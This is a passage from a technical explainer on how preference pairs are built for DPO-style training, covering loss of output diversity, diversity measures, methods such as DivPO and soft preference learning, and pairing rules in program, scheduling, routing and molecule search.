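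A developer can distinguish some of these cases by saving the pools from the first round and rescoring them with the current judge. If the gap in an old pool is narrower than it was under the original judge, the judge has changed. If the gap is the same and an independent evaluator clearly prefers the new outputs, the narrower gap in newer pools reflects improvement. If the new outputs are more alike but no better, further rounds on the same prompts are unlikely to help.

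## When pairing narrows what the model produces

Training can make a model's outputs more alike and still improve it. If a model solves a problem half the time and otherwise fails in many different ways, learning to solve it every time removes most of its variety, but the user loses nothing. Narrowing is any loss of variety beyond what comes from removing bad outputs. Suppose that before training, half of the model's correct solutions used algebra and half used geometry. If that split stays the same, the model has only stopped making mistakes, but if 95% of its solutions now use algebra, it has also narrowed.

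Narrowing reduces what a user gains from sampling repeatedly. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared two models that each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems. One had twice as much variety among its correct answers. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised that model's accuracy by 15 points and the other's by 7.

### Measuring variety

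The simplest measure of variety is the number of distinct items, such as first names among invented characters, divided by the number of outputs. This ratio falls as the sample grows, because a model that has already produced 5,000 names will repeat many of them in the next 5,000.

Counting distinct words or texts misses repetition of ideas, so researchers also compare meanings. An embedding model turns each output into a vector, and the average distance between vectors shows how much the meanings differ. The Vendi Score uses the same vectors to estimate the effective number of modes, or clearly different outputs:

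$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

The λ values are the eigenvalues of the pairwise similarity matrix, divided by the number of outputs. The score is 1 if all outputs have the same meaning and equals the number of outputs if they are all unrelated.

Suppose a model writes 16 differently worded solutions using two unrelated methods, and the embeddings register only the method.

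| Solutions by each method | Distinct texts | Mean embedding distance | Effective modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 8 | 16 | 0.53 | 2.00 |
| 15 and 1 | 16 | 0.13 | 1.26 |
| 16 and 0 | 16 | 0 | 1.00 |

Measures of diversity can move in opposite directions. Karouzos and colleagues gave story prompts to the reasoning version of Olmo 3 and found that its stories were more similar after post-training, even though their wording was more varied. The embedding distance between stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while the score for distinct phrases rose from 0.23 to 0.80.

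None of these measures separates narrowing from the removal of errors. For tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues therefore computed embedding distance both for all 16 outputs and for the correct ones alone. The part of the decline that also appears among correct outputs is narrowing. Narrowing made up 83% of the decline on a test of instruction following, 57% to 64% in mathematics, 38% on one programming benchmark and under 10% on another.

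### Does top-k versus random protect variety?

There is a plausible argument that it does. The rule picks several winners per prompt, and its density ratio is nearly flat across the best outputs, so training has little reason to prefer one good output to another. For this to protect variety in practice, equally good kinds of output must keep their shares, rare kinds must get into the pairs, and the evaluator must not favour one kind. (A "kind" here is a group of outputs that take the same approach, such as one method of proof or one plot.)

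In expectation, equally good kinds do keep their shares. If a kind supplies 10% of the policy's outputs and scores no better or worse than the rest, it supplies on average 10% of the winners and 10% of the losers, and the pushes in the two directions cancel. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, prove a related result for models retrained on selected samples of their own, with no losers. When each selection is made from a large number of candidates, one round gives

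$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}$$

where p_t is the model's distribution after t rounds and r is the reward. Two outputs with equal rewards are multiplied by the same factor, so the ratio between them never changes. If the starting model can produce outputs with the highest reward, repeated rounds lead to its original distribution restricted to those outputs.

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026) argue in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* that DPO makes correct outputs equally probable. In their simplified version of DPO, training raises a correct output's probability less as that probability grows, so rarer correct outputs catch up. But this version compares every output's probability with the same fixed value, whereas real DPO compares it with the output's own probability under the reference model. Real DPO should therefore pull equally good outputs back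 towards their relative probabilities under the reference model, not towards equal probabilities.

That pull is weak. Suppose chance has doubled the odds of kind A against kind B since training began. At beta = 0.1, a pair has a weight of 0.483 if A beats B and 0.517 if B beats A. If the developer replaces the reference model after each round, even this small correction disappears.

An experiment in *Diverse Preference Optimization* comes close to testing the claim about equal shares. The researchers prompted Llama 3.1 8B to generate a person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation, in a fixed data format. For ordinary DPO, winners were drawn from the outputs in the correct format and losers from the rest, so the rule favoured no name, city or job. The researchers sampled 10,000 outputs from each model. The counts of distinct names below are calculated from the published percentages.

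| Model | Valid outputs | Distinct names, as a share of valid outputs | Distinct names | Average share for names, cities and jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 4,551 | 30.5% | 1,386 | 24.1% |
| Offline DPO | 9,925 | 23.0% | 2,278 | 20.4% |
| Online DPO | 9,999 | 11.6% | 1,161 | 8.5% |

The lower percentage after offline DPO, which used pairs sampled once in advance, is weak evidence of narrowing, because the trained model produced more than twice as many valid outputs and a larger sample contains more repeats. Online DPO did narrow the model, which produced fewer distinct names than the original even though it produced more than twice as many valid outputs.

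Online DPO also narrowed the model's outputs far more than offline DPO did. The team attributes this to less varied outputs producing less varied pairs for the next training step. Part of the difference may be due to longer training, though, because the online model came from step 400 and the offline model from step 50.

It is less clear why online DPO narrowed at all when the rule favoured no name. Some names may have happened to appear more often in correctly formatted outputs. The squeezing effect may also have contributed, because invalid outputs became extremely rare during training. Chance differences between batches could also have accumulated, since there was only one prompt.

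### How chance and bias remove good outputs

A kind of response that makes up 10% of the model's output is missing from a pool of ten 35% of the time. A pool of 64 nearly always contains it, but if it scores like the rest, it is absent from the top three 73% of the time, whatever the size of the pool. Keeping the top 19 of 64 as winners, about the same fraction as three of ten, lowers that to 14%.

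If a kind of output is missing from the winners in one round, the policy can still produce it in the next, but its share can drift. As a toy model, suppose that for one prompt, the policy moves 30% of the way towards the mix of kinds among its winners in each round. After ten rounds, the chance that two of its outputs differ in kind falls on average to 39% of its starting value with one winner per round, and to 74% with three. A habit shared by thousands of prompts, such as answering in a table, drifts much less because the luck averages out across them, which can't happen for a plot that suits only one story title.

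Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar simulated this kind of drift with eight correct outputs, four incorrect ones and a training rule that rewarded all correct outputs equally. With batches of 16, one output came to dominate after about 4,700 steps in the median run, but with batches of 64, none had by step 5,000. Their simulated DPO avoided the problem, but they had built the equalising push into its update rule.

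A biased evaluator moves the shares steadily in one direction. Suppose two kinds are equally good and equally common, but the evaluator overrates kind A by a tenth of a standard deviation. In a pool of ten, this multiplies A's odds of supplying the winner by about 1.17 when k = 1 and 1.11 when k = 3. If the policy fully imitates its winners in each round and the spread of scores stays the same, A's share grows as follows:

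| Rounds | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 68% | 63% | 59% |
| 10 | 82% | 74% | 68% |
| 20 | 96% | 89% | 81% |

With three winners instead of one, A still reaches the same share, but it needs about 44% more rounds. Picking losers at random from outside the top k doesn't offset the bias either, because A is slightly less common among them. If the spread of quality shrinks during training while the bias stays the same size, A's share grows even faster.

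Ferbach and colleagues observed such a process in an image generator trained on ten classes. In each round they drew 50,000 samples and kept 2,500, favouring images that a classifier could identify with confidence. This reward was not meant to favour any class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the class shares became increasingly uneven. When real images made up two-thirds of each training set, the shares stayed roughly equal and the average reward still rose.

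Evaluators of text are biased too. Besides the familiar preferences for length and for the judge's own writing, *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) lists a preference for text the judge can easily predict. People may share this preference. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that annotators tend to favour responses to which a base model assigns higher probability, even when the responses are equally correct. Researchers call this typicality bias, and it particularly threatens variety because it favours responses that are already common.

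One possible remedy is to use several evaluators, which helps only if their biases differ. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) found that repeated retraining on outputs selected by one reward reduced variety the most, while selecting some outputs by each of several rewards preserved more of it. A balanced mix of two rewards also preserved varied wording in a language model with 1.5 billion parameters.

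### Choosing rare winners and common losers

A pairing rule can also counteract narrowing. *Diverse Preference Optimization*, or DivPO, pairs a good but unusual output, as the chosen one, with a poor but common output, as the rejected one. A threshold sets how much of the score range counts as near the top or bottom. At 0% the rule is the same as best-versus-worst, and at 50% every output is a candidate. DivPO then trains on these pairs with the ordinary DPO loss.

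The method needs a measure of how unusual an output is. The team tried the policy's probability for the output, the frequency of its words among the candidates, and another language model's assessment.

In the task with invented people, all valid outputs had the same score, so the rule mostly paired a rare valid person with a common one. The team also added random pairs of valid and invalid outputs to keep the format correct. With word frequency as the measure, online DivPO raised the average share of distinct names, cities and jobs to 54.1%, and 99.8% of its outputs were valid. The paper describes this as an improvement of "up to 45.6%" over online DPO, but that figure is in percentage points, and the share was more than six times as high as online DPO's.

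In a task with varying scores, the model had to list five words for a story with a given title. The team sampled 100 responses for each of 5,000 titles and scored them with ArmoRM. The table gives results for new titles, with rarity measured by the policy's own probability. Sixteen five-word responses could contain at most 80 distinct words.

| Training | Distinct words in 16 responses | Average reward | Win rate against the original model |
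|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8 | 0.118 | – |
| Supervised, on the best response | 22.8 | 0.175 | 83% |
| DPO, best-versus-worst | 31.1 | 0.176 | 84% |
| DivPO, threshold 1% | 26.2 | 0.175 | 88% |
| DivPO, threshold 10% | 34.3 | 0.172 | 84% |
| DivPO, threshold 30% | 54.3 | 0.165 | 68% |
| DivPO, threshold 50% | 72.1 | 0.145 | 40% |

At 10%, DivPO gained a little variety over ordinary DPO with almost no loss of quality. At 30%, it used 75% more distinct words, but its win rate was 16 points lower. At 50%, the model lost most comparisons with the original model. Its average reward was still higher, probably because the original sometimes ignored the five-word limit and the team gave those responses a reward of zero.

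Some of the added variety may just be rare vocabulary. For the title "The Eyes of the World", the DPO model used "witness" eleven times in 16 responses, while the DivPO model's words included "perspicacious" and "ennui". When the untrained Llama model turned the word lists into one-paragraph stories, DivPO's advantage over DPO at the 30% threshold shrank from 75% to 15%.

DivPO can counter drift and bias in a way that top-k versus random cannot, because it makes rare kinds of output more common among the winners than among the losers. It protects only outputs that still appear in the pool and score well enough to qualify. The measure of rarity also has to match the variety the developer wants.

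### Variety lost before preference training

Sometimes a model's outputs have lost most of their variety before the developer builds any pairs. Karouzos and colleagues tracked this loss across 13 saved versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, sampling 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks. The Think version reasons before answering and the Instruct version answers directly. RL-Zero skips supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The table shows how much each stage changed average embedding distance, as a percentage of the base model's value.

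| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The team attributes Think's early loss of variety to its supervised data, which came from only two teacher models. Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model but then trained on data from more sources. It recovered about 40% of the lost variety, but DPO then removed much of what it had recovered. DPO removed about a tenth of the remaining variety in Think and more than a third in Instruct, so its effect depended heavily on the earlier stages.

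In a few cases DPO restored a little variety. Think's embedding distance rose slightly on three mathematics and coding tasks, and Instruct's rose on school mathematics. The team suggests that DPO can partly correct a model that supervised training has made too uniform.

RL-Zero kept nearly all its variety but was much less reliable. Its variants solved 50% to 61% of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think. The figures in the table cover all outputs, both right and wrong, so some of the variety it kept consisted of different mistakes.

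Other research attributes less of the narrowing to supervised fine-tuning. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study in which supervised training preserved variety and DPO reduced it. After alignment, for 40% to 79% of the questions in a truthfulness test, all the answers to the same question had the same meaning. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that supervised training can increase or reduce variety, depending on the model and the data. The results for Think and Instruct fit that finding.

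The Olmo study provides little evidence about pairing rules because most of its winners and losers came from outside models rather than the policy's own pool.

### Does the loss favour the majority?

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, blame the training objective instead of the data. If a fraction p of people prefer one answer to another, they show that the best policy under RLHF or DPO gives it a probability proportional to

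$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,p^{1/\beta}$$

With two possible answers and beta = 0.1, the DPO optimum given earlier amplifies the majority preference. If 80% of people prefer answer A to answer B and the reference model gives both the same probability, the policy produces A 99.9999% of the time. If 55% prefer A, the policy produces it 88% of the time.

When people like two synonyms exactly equally, the formula leaves the reference model's shares unchanged, although Slocum and colleagues suggest that the best policy would nearly always choose one of two synonyms that people like about equally. The formula does amplify small departures from equality. A 52% preference becomes 69% at beta = 0.1 and 99.97% at beta = 0.01.

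Pairing by score can make the problem worse, because the higher-scoring output wins every time. If a reward model has learned that 55% of people prefer answer A to answer B, A still wins every pairing of the two, so the training data shows a unanimous preference before DPO applies the exponent. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) describes versions of DPO that can treat two similarly preferred outputs as a tie.

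The remedy that Slocum and colleagues propose is called Soft Preference Learning. In ordinary DPO, beta controls both how strongly the reference model influences the policy and how sharply the policy concentrates on preferred outputs. The new loss gives each job its own setting:

$$L = -\log\sigma\left(\alpha\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi(y_l|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

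The best policy is then proportional to π_ref^(β/α) × p^(1/α). When α = β, this is DPO. At α = 1, an 80% preference stays at 80% if the reference model favours neither answer.

Slocum and colleagues found that values between these extremes worked best. They trained Mistral 7B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and got a better trade-off between variety and quality than by raising DPO's sampling temperature. One of their examples sets α to twice β. If β is 0.1, that still turns an 80% preference into 99.9%, so the policy remains far from proportional. Larger values of α reduced quality, possibly because much of the disagreement in the data was noise, in which case favouring the majority helps to cancel errors.

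### Do repeated rounds amplify a trait?

A preference too weak to matter in one round of selection could become strong after many. Ferbach and colleagues prove that, with many candidates per selection, t rounds have the same effect as a single RLHF run with beta = 1/t, so the starting model constrains the result less with each round.

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* tested whether a trait grows when a model repeatedly trains on its own outputs. The researchers first gave models a trait such as superstitious optimism, sycophancy or contempt for humanity. In supervised training, each round started again from the original model and trained it to imitate the previous round's outputs. The trait usually persisted or faded. In a related test with free-form documents, the trait grew by the researchers' definition in only 12 of 270 runs.

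The results were different with DPO, where the winners came from the latest model and the losers from the original one, to imitate users who always prefer the newer version. Traits grew reliably across a wide range of settings when each round continued from the previous round's weights, but the growth mostly stopped when each round restarted from the original model. The one exception combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset, and there the growth ended after the second round.

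This was a harsher test than ordinary pairing from one pool, because every winner came from a model with more of the trait than the model that wrote the loser. All the pairs therefore pushed in the same direction, whereas top-k versus random pushes a trait consistently only if the evaluator rewards it. Restarting also reset both the weights and the reference model, and the experiment doesn't show which mattered more.

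A trait can grow without making the outputs narrower. In the DPO runs, a measure of how many continuations are plausible under the model rose at first as the trait grew, so the model was expressing the trait in more ways. The measure fell only in runs where the text became much less coherent. A developer who tracks only variety could therefore miss a steady change in the model's character.

### How much is due to pairing?

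The best evidence that pairing matters comes from the task with invented people. Online DPO and online DivPO started from the same model and used the same loss for a similar number of steps, but the share of distinct attributes was 8.5% with DPO's pairs and 54.1% with DivPO's. In the story task, the DivPO team also varied beta and the sampling temperature for the baseline models, and DivPO's outputs were at least as varied as theirs at any given level of quality. Both tasks are small, and variety is easier to measure in short lists than in essays or proofs.

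The Olmo results show that the choice of supervised data can matter more than anything that happens during DPO. If the policy gives almost the same answer every time it is sampled, ranking those samples cannot bring back the missing alternatives. The formula from Slocum and colleagues gives reason to expect narrowing under any pairing rule when beta is small and preferences are uneven.

Top-k versus random probably narrows a model less than best-versus-random does, because it slows both drift and the growth of evaluator bias. No published experiment seems to have measured this. A fair test would train several copies of one model on the same prompts, changing only k, and compare how varied their good outputs are after each round, using the same number of outputs from each copy. It would also measure the starting model's variety as a baseline.

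## Pairing inside repeated search for better solutions

A search for a better program, molecule or delivery route keeps only the best outputs it finds, so losing variety can hurt it more than a drop in average quality would. Suppose a model's scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and training raises the mean to 0.5 but cuts the standard deviation to 0.7. On average, the best of ten outputs rises only from 1.54 to 1.58, while the best of 1,000 falls from 3.24 to 2.77. The trained model is therefore better for someone who reads a single answer but worse for a developer who samples thousands of programs.

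Labels are also more reliable in this kind of search. A program can usually compute the length of a route or the number of bins that a packing method needs, so a developer doesn't need a wide gap in scores to label the better output correctly. A good pair helps the model find a better solution than it has found so far, without limiting it to one kind of solution.

### Program search in EvoTune

EvoTune, the method in *Algorithm Discovery With LLMs*, alternates between search and DPO. It stores every working program in a database. Each prompt contains two stored programs with different scores and an instruction to write a better one. The model writes eight answers to each prompt, each with a program and the reasoning behind it. EvoTune scores the programs by running them on a fixed set of problems. After every 400 prompts, or 3,200 answers, it trains the model with DPO.

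EvoTune builds pairs by applying the upper-half-versus-lower-half rule to the working programs from each prompt. It matches the halves at random and uses each answer at most once in these pairs. Programs that crash or run too long are paired with working ones as extra losers. If six of the eight answers work, the halves give three pairs, and the two failed answers add two more if each appears once. EvoTune then drops pairs whose winner scores below the 30th percentile of the answers written since the last round of training. This minimum rises as the search improves, and the weakest early winners drop out.

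The team took several steps to preserve variety. The database consists of six separate groups of programs, called islands, and each prompt draws on only one of them, so a successful idea can't take over the whole database. Every round of DPO restarts from the original model, and the training data include strong programs from all stages of the search. Beta is fairly high, at 0.4. The team also replaced the usual model margin with

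$$m = \beta\left[\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}{\pi(y_l|x)} - \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}{\pi(y_w|x)}\right]$$

This version comes from using the forward KL divergence, which penalizes the policy for abandoning outputs that the reference model can produce. It limits how much the loss can fall by making a winner more probable, so training puts less weight on programs it has already reinforced. If a winner becomes ten times as probable while the loser's probability stays the same, the push on the winner falls to 8% of its starting strength, compared with 57% under ordinary DPO at the same beta.

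The baseline was a search modelled on FunSearch, an earlier method that never trains its model. The team tested EvoTune and the baseline on three tasks: packing items into bins as they arrive, guiding a search for short round trips between cities (the travelling salesman problem), and fitting blocks onto a grid. The table shows the average optimality gap of the 50 best programs after 22,400 answers, over ten runs. The gap is how far a result falls short of the best possible one, or of a theoretical limit, so lower is better. Each cell gives the baseline's figure first, then EvoTune's.

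| Task | Llama 3.2 1B | Phi 3.5 Mini | Granite 3.1 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin packing | 4.35 → 3.73 | 3.60 → 3.12 | 3.33 → 3.18 |
| Travelling salesman | 2.565 → 2.554 | 2.583 → 2.551 | 2.534 → 2.504 |
| Block fitting | 0.148 → 0.126 | 0.125 → 0.115 | 0.111 → 0.105 |

EvoTune did better than the baseline in all nine comparisons, and its programs also did better on new problems. The improvement was very small for the travelling salesman problem, probably because the program only guides an existing search method. Both searches generated the same number of answers, but EvoTune also used computing time for training, which the baseline could have used to generate more answers.

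Nearly every training run raised the average score, but the team had to tune the settings carefully to improve the best programs. This is consistent with training easily shifting the average but sometimes also reducing the spread. EvoTune's programs had more distinct scores than the baseline's, and the team used this count to detect overfitting early.

None of these runs changed the pairing rule, so they show only that training on such pairs can help a search. In a bin-packing test with the Llama model, ordinary DPO also beat the baseline, but its programs had fewer distinct scores and were slightly worse than those from the forward-KL version. In another bin-packing test, with the Granite model, supervised fine-tuning on high-scoring programs was better than no training but did worse than DPO at every learning rate.

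### One winner against evenly spaced losers

*BOPO* compares pairing rules directly. Its main test is job-shop scheduling, in which a small neural network assigns tasks to machines one at a time to finish all the jobs as early as possible. For each problem, the method samples 255 schedules and adds a "greedy" one, built by taking the most probable choice at every step. It ranks all 256 and keeps every sixteenth, starting with the best (the 1st, 17th, 33rd and so on to the 241st). It then pairs the best schedule, as the winner, with each of the other 15 it kept.

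If scores are normally distributed, the winner lies about 2.8 standard deviations above the mean and the highest-scoring loser about 1.5. The losers' average score is close to the mean, and the 15 worst schedules never appear in a pair. The rule resembles best-versus-random, but it excludes near ties and extreme failures, which worked least well as losers when Xiao and colleagues tested language models.

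The team then changed one part of the method at a time. The table shows how far the trained networks' schedules were from the best known schedules on a standard benchmark.

| Change | Average optimality gap |
|---|---|
| None | 13.3% |
| Keep 16 schedules at random | 14.0% |
| Keep the 16 worst | 14.1% |
| Keep the 16 best | 15.6% |
| Pair the 16 with one another, not only with the best | 14.1% |
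| Leave out the greedy schedule | 14.4% |

The cleanest test of how to choose losers keeps the 16 best schedules as winners and varies only the losers. Training with losers from the top 6% of the pool gave much worse results than training with evenly spaced ones. Wrong labels can't explain this, since the finishing times are exact. The winners and losers may have been too alike to teach the network much, or training may have been wasted on making good schedules less likely.

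Two of the other changes may also have affected the winner. A random 16 of the 256 schedules include the best one only 6% of the time, so unless the program always kept that schedule, the network trained on weaker winners. With the 16 worst schedules, the winner could have been the one ranked 241st. In that case, a result of 14.1% would be surprisingly good, similar to the gains from weak winners that Geng and colleagues found.

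The greedy schedule mattered about as much as most of the pairing choices, so how a developer fills the pool can matter as much as how the pairs are built. The averages have no standard errors, so differences of less than a point are uncertain, but the full method was best or tied for best on all eight problem sizes. Keeping 16 schedules worked better than keeping 4, 8 or 32. Keeping more schedules gives more pairs, but the schedules in them are more alike.

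Training with losers seems to have helped. On another benchmark, the same network had an average gap of 9.6% when trained to imitate only the best sampled schedules, and 7.5% when trained with BOPO. BOPO also added the greedy schedule and used its own loss function, so the losers may not account for the whole difference.

### Rankings for when reward differences fade

Many routing and scheduling systems learn through REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method that multiplies the update for each solution by its reward minus a baseline, such as the average reward. As the policy improves, its solutions become almost equally good, these differences approach zero and learning slows down. *Preference Optimization for Combinatorial Optimization Problems* addresses this by turning the rewards into rankings. The method compares all the sampled solutions to a problem with one another and uses this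 loss for each pair:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\alpha\,[\log\pi(y_w|x)-\log\pi(y_l|x)]\big)$$

Here α replaces beta, and there is no reference model. The loss depends only on which route is shorter, so a route that is 0.1% shorter than another produces the same loss as one that is 10% shorter. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, does not change the loss.

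On travelling salesman problems with 100 cities, a widely used network called POMO came within 0.15% of the best routes when trained with REINFORCE and within 0.07% when trained with rankings. With rankings, it needed about 80 passes through the training data to match its REINFORCE result after 200. For delivery routes with limited vehicle capacity, rankings reduced the gap from 1.76% to 1.37%. However, an older network did slightly worse with rankings on 20-city problems, with a gap of 0.33% compared with 0.28%. These experiments compare two training objectives rather than two pairing rules.

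In the method's final stage, a simple local search makes small changes to each route, such as removing two links and reconnecting the pieces differently. The improved route becomes the winner and the original becomes the loser. The two may be nearly identical in layout and length, but the label is correct, and the winner may be better than any route the policy can produce yet.

This stage cut POMO's gap from 0.07% to 0.03% on the 100-city problem and from 1.37% to 1.19% on the delivery problem. The team reports that ordinary training had stopped helping by then, so the new pairs probably account for most of the improvement.

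Such close pairs worked well, while *BOPO* reported a poor result for the 16 best schedules, possibly because two good schedules from the same pool can differ in many irrelevant ways. A local-search pair differs only in the changes that made the winner better.

### Putting the gap back into the loss

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, object that rankings throw away useful information that the program has already computed. They study problems in which the solver has to choose what to include, such as which stops to make within a travel budget. Solutions to these problems can differ widely in reward. Their method, RWPO, multiplies the loss for each pair by

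$$w = 1 + \lambda\,\frac{\Delta}{\bar\Delta}$$

where Δ is the pair's score gap, Δ̄ is the average gap in the batch, and λ is 0.5 or 1 depending on the problem. At λ = 1, a near tie has a weight of about 1, a pair with the average gap has a weight of 2, and a pair with three times the average gap has a weight of 4.

The main version of RWPO also trains on every pair with the labels reversed, at a weight of 1. This gives each pair a finite target, whereas training on rankings alone makes the target odds infinite, however small the gap between the solutions. For a single pair, the loss is lowest when the modelled odds of the better solution winning are w to 1, where w is the weight on the correctly labelled pair. When two solutions nearly tie, w is close to 1 and the target probabilities are almost equal, so the loss doesn't push the policy towards a solution that is only trivially better.

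On the travel-budget problem with 100 stops, rankings and RWPO performed almost equally, with average rewards of 33.26 and 33.29. When the team tested the same models on problems with 500 stops, the reward was 35.7 with rankings and 74.9 with RWPO. It was 65.1 for POMO with reinforcement learning, which also uses the size of the reward. The pattern was similar for the knapsack problem, in which the solver chooses items to fit a weight limit. But on a routing problem with uncertain prizes, rankings did slightly better than RWPO at 500 stops.

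RWPO changes both the weights and the labels, so the comparison doesn't show how much the gap weights contribute on their own, though the training curves give some indication. On the 100-stop problem, rankings, RWPO without reversed pairs and RWPO with them all reached similar best rewards. The average reward was unstable under rankings, steadier under RWPO and steadiest when RWPO included the reversed pairs. A search that keeps only its best solution gains little from a steadier average, but it would benefit from better results on larger problems.

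*BOPO* uses the gap differently. Its loss multiplies the difference in log-probability per step by the ratio of the two finishing times, so a loser that takes 1,200 minutes against the winner's 1,000 gives a factor of 1.2. With the same pairing method, removing this factor raised the average gap on the benchmark in the table from 12.9% to 13.2%, and using DPO's loss raised it to 13.6%. These figures are lower than those in the table because the networks could sample more schedules per test problem. The choice of loss therefore mattered less than avoiding losers from the top of the pool.

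Yang, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *APO2CS*, use the gap in two places. They rescale it to a number γ that runs from near 0 for a near tie to 1 for the widest gap in the pool. They then multiply the loss by 1 + γ and add bγ to the margin inside the sigmoid, where b is a setting. Multiplying the loss gives wide-gap pairs more weight, but adding to the margin treats those pairs as already partly learned, which takes weight away. When the policy gives both solutions the same probability, the combined weight is

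$$(1+\gamma)\,\sigma(-b\gamma)$$

The starting weight is 0.5 for a near tie. For the pair with the widest gap, it is 0.54 if b = 1 and only 0.24 if b = 2. Above about b = 1.1, the widest pair starts with less weight than a near tie, which is the opposite of what the method is meant to do. Yang and colleagues also compare partial solutions, so that the policy gets feedback on individual stretches of a route.

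### Similar losers in molecule design

Scores in molecule design are usually computed, but they are often predictions that can be wrong, such as a program's estimate of how strongly a molecule will bind to a protein.

*MCCE* (Ran, Li and colleagues, 2026) searches for drug-like molecules with two language models that take turns, a frozen GPT-4o and a trainable Qwen 2.5 7B. In each prompt, a model receives two parent molecules and has to propose two new ones. The team first trained Qwen with DPO on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring molecules from the same prompt, but the loss oscillated. They think the cause was very different answers to the same prompt.

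Their solution was to measure how similar each new molecule is to its prompt and drop those more than one standard deviation from the average similarity. Winners normally come from the top 30% of scores and losers from the bottom 30%. They look first in a narrow band of above-average similarity, then in wider bands if they find nothing. The winner and loser should therefore both resemble the parent molecules, though they don't have to resemble each other.

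With DPO, the best molecule's score averaged 4.35 over five runs, compared with 4.24 when the team used supervised fine-tuning instead and 4.19 when the two models worked together without training. The standard deviations ranged from 0.15 to 0.25, so the advantage is uncertain.

The team also tested variations of the filter. Changing the 30% cutoff to 20% or 40%, using only the widest similarity band, or switching to another measure of similarity gave scores between 4.29 and 4.36. These tests compare pairing rules directly, but the differences are within the variation between runs. None of them removed the filter completely, so the main evidence for it is the team's account of the unstable loss.

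MCCE's molecules were less varied than those from the five outside methods, scoring 0.48 for diversity compared with 0.58 to 0.67. Training also increased repetition, though DPO did so less than supervised fine-tuning. About 75% of the molecules were unique when the two models worked together without training, compared with 66% with DPO and 57% with supervised fine-tuning.

Because the binding scores came from learned predictors, the team checked the final molecules with a separate docking program, which also predicted stronger binding to the target protein. For one of the two proteins that the drug should avoid, the learned predictor estimated slightly stronger binding than before the search, while the docking program estimated weaker binding.

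*PepALD* also pairs winners with the hard losers most similar to them. Before pairing, it keeps the selection varied with maximal marginal relevance, a rule that lowers a candidate's rank if it is similar to candidates already chosen. It moves from easy losers to harder ones over the rounds. Easy losers are useful at first because an early policy still makes obvious mistakes, and the model can learn finer distinctions from later pairs.

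Losers this close to the winner increase the risk of likelihood displacement. PepALD therefore uses a loss based on a version of DPO that adds a penalty if the winner becomes less probable than under the reference model. PepALD improved its scores for binding and for passing through cell membranes, but it combines this loss with a new pairing method, so the contribution of the pairs is unknown.

### Scores from a fallible judge

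Some of these findings should also apply to language models that learn from a reward model or an AI judge. BOPO's result for losers near the top of the pool is likely one of them, because training on those losers worked badly even with perfect labels, and a judge would mislabel some pairs. But BOPO's scheduling network has only about 350,000 parameters and trains on fresh samples at every step, so the size of the effect may be very different in a language model.

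Outputs that fail an automatic check, such as code that doesn't run, can also be useful losers when a judge scores everything else. Once these failures become rare, a developer should limit their share of the pairs to avoid the squeezing effect.

Building every pair around a single best output is riskier with a judge, because one overrated answer could win all 15 of BOPO's pairs.

Pairs built from small improvements are also less reliable. A program can confirm that one route is 0.1% shorter than another, but a judge may not be able to tell whether a minor edit improved an essay.

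Gap weights, like a minimum gap, favour pairs that contain a rare, large error by the judge. Suppose a prompt has ten answers, and the judge scores one flawed answer five standard deviations above the average. The flawed answer appears in 9 of the 45 possible pairs, so without weighting it has 20% of the influence. With RWPO's weights at λ = 1 and a typical average gap of 1.13 standard deviations, its share rises to about 40%. Capping the weights would limit this effect.

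EvoTune also needs stable scores because it restarts from the original model and trains on the whole search history. A program from the first round keeps the same score as long as the test problems stay the same. If the scores came from a judge that was still being trained, a developer would need to rescore old answers before using them in new pairs.
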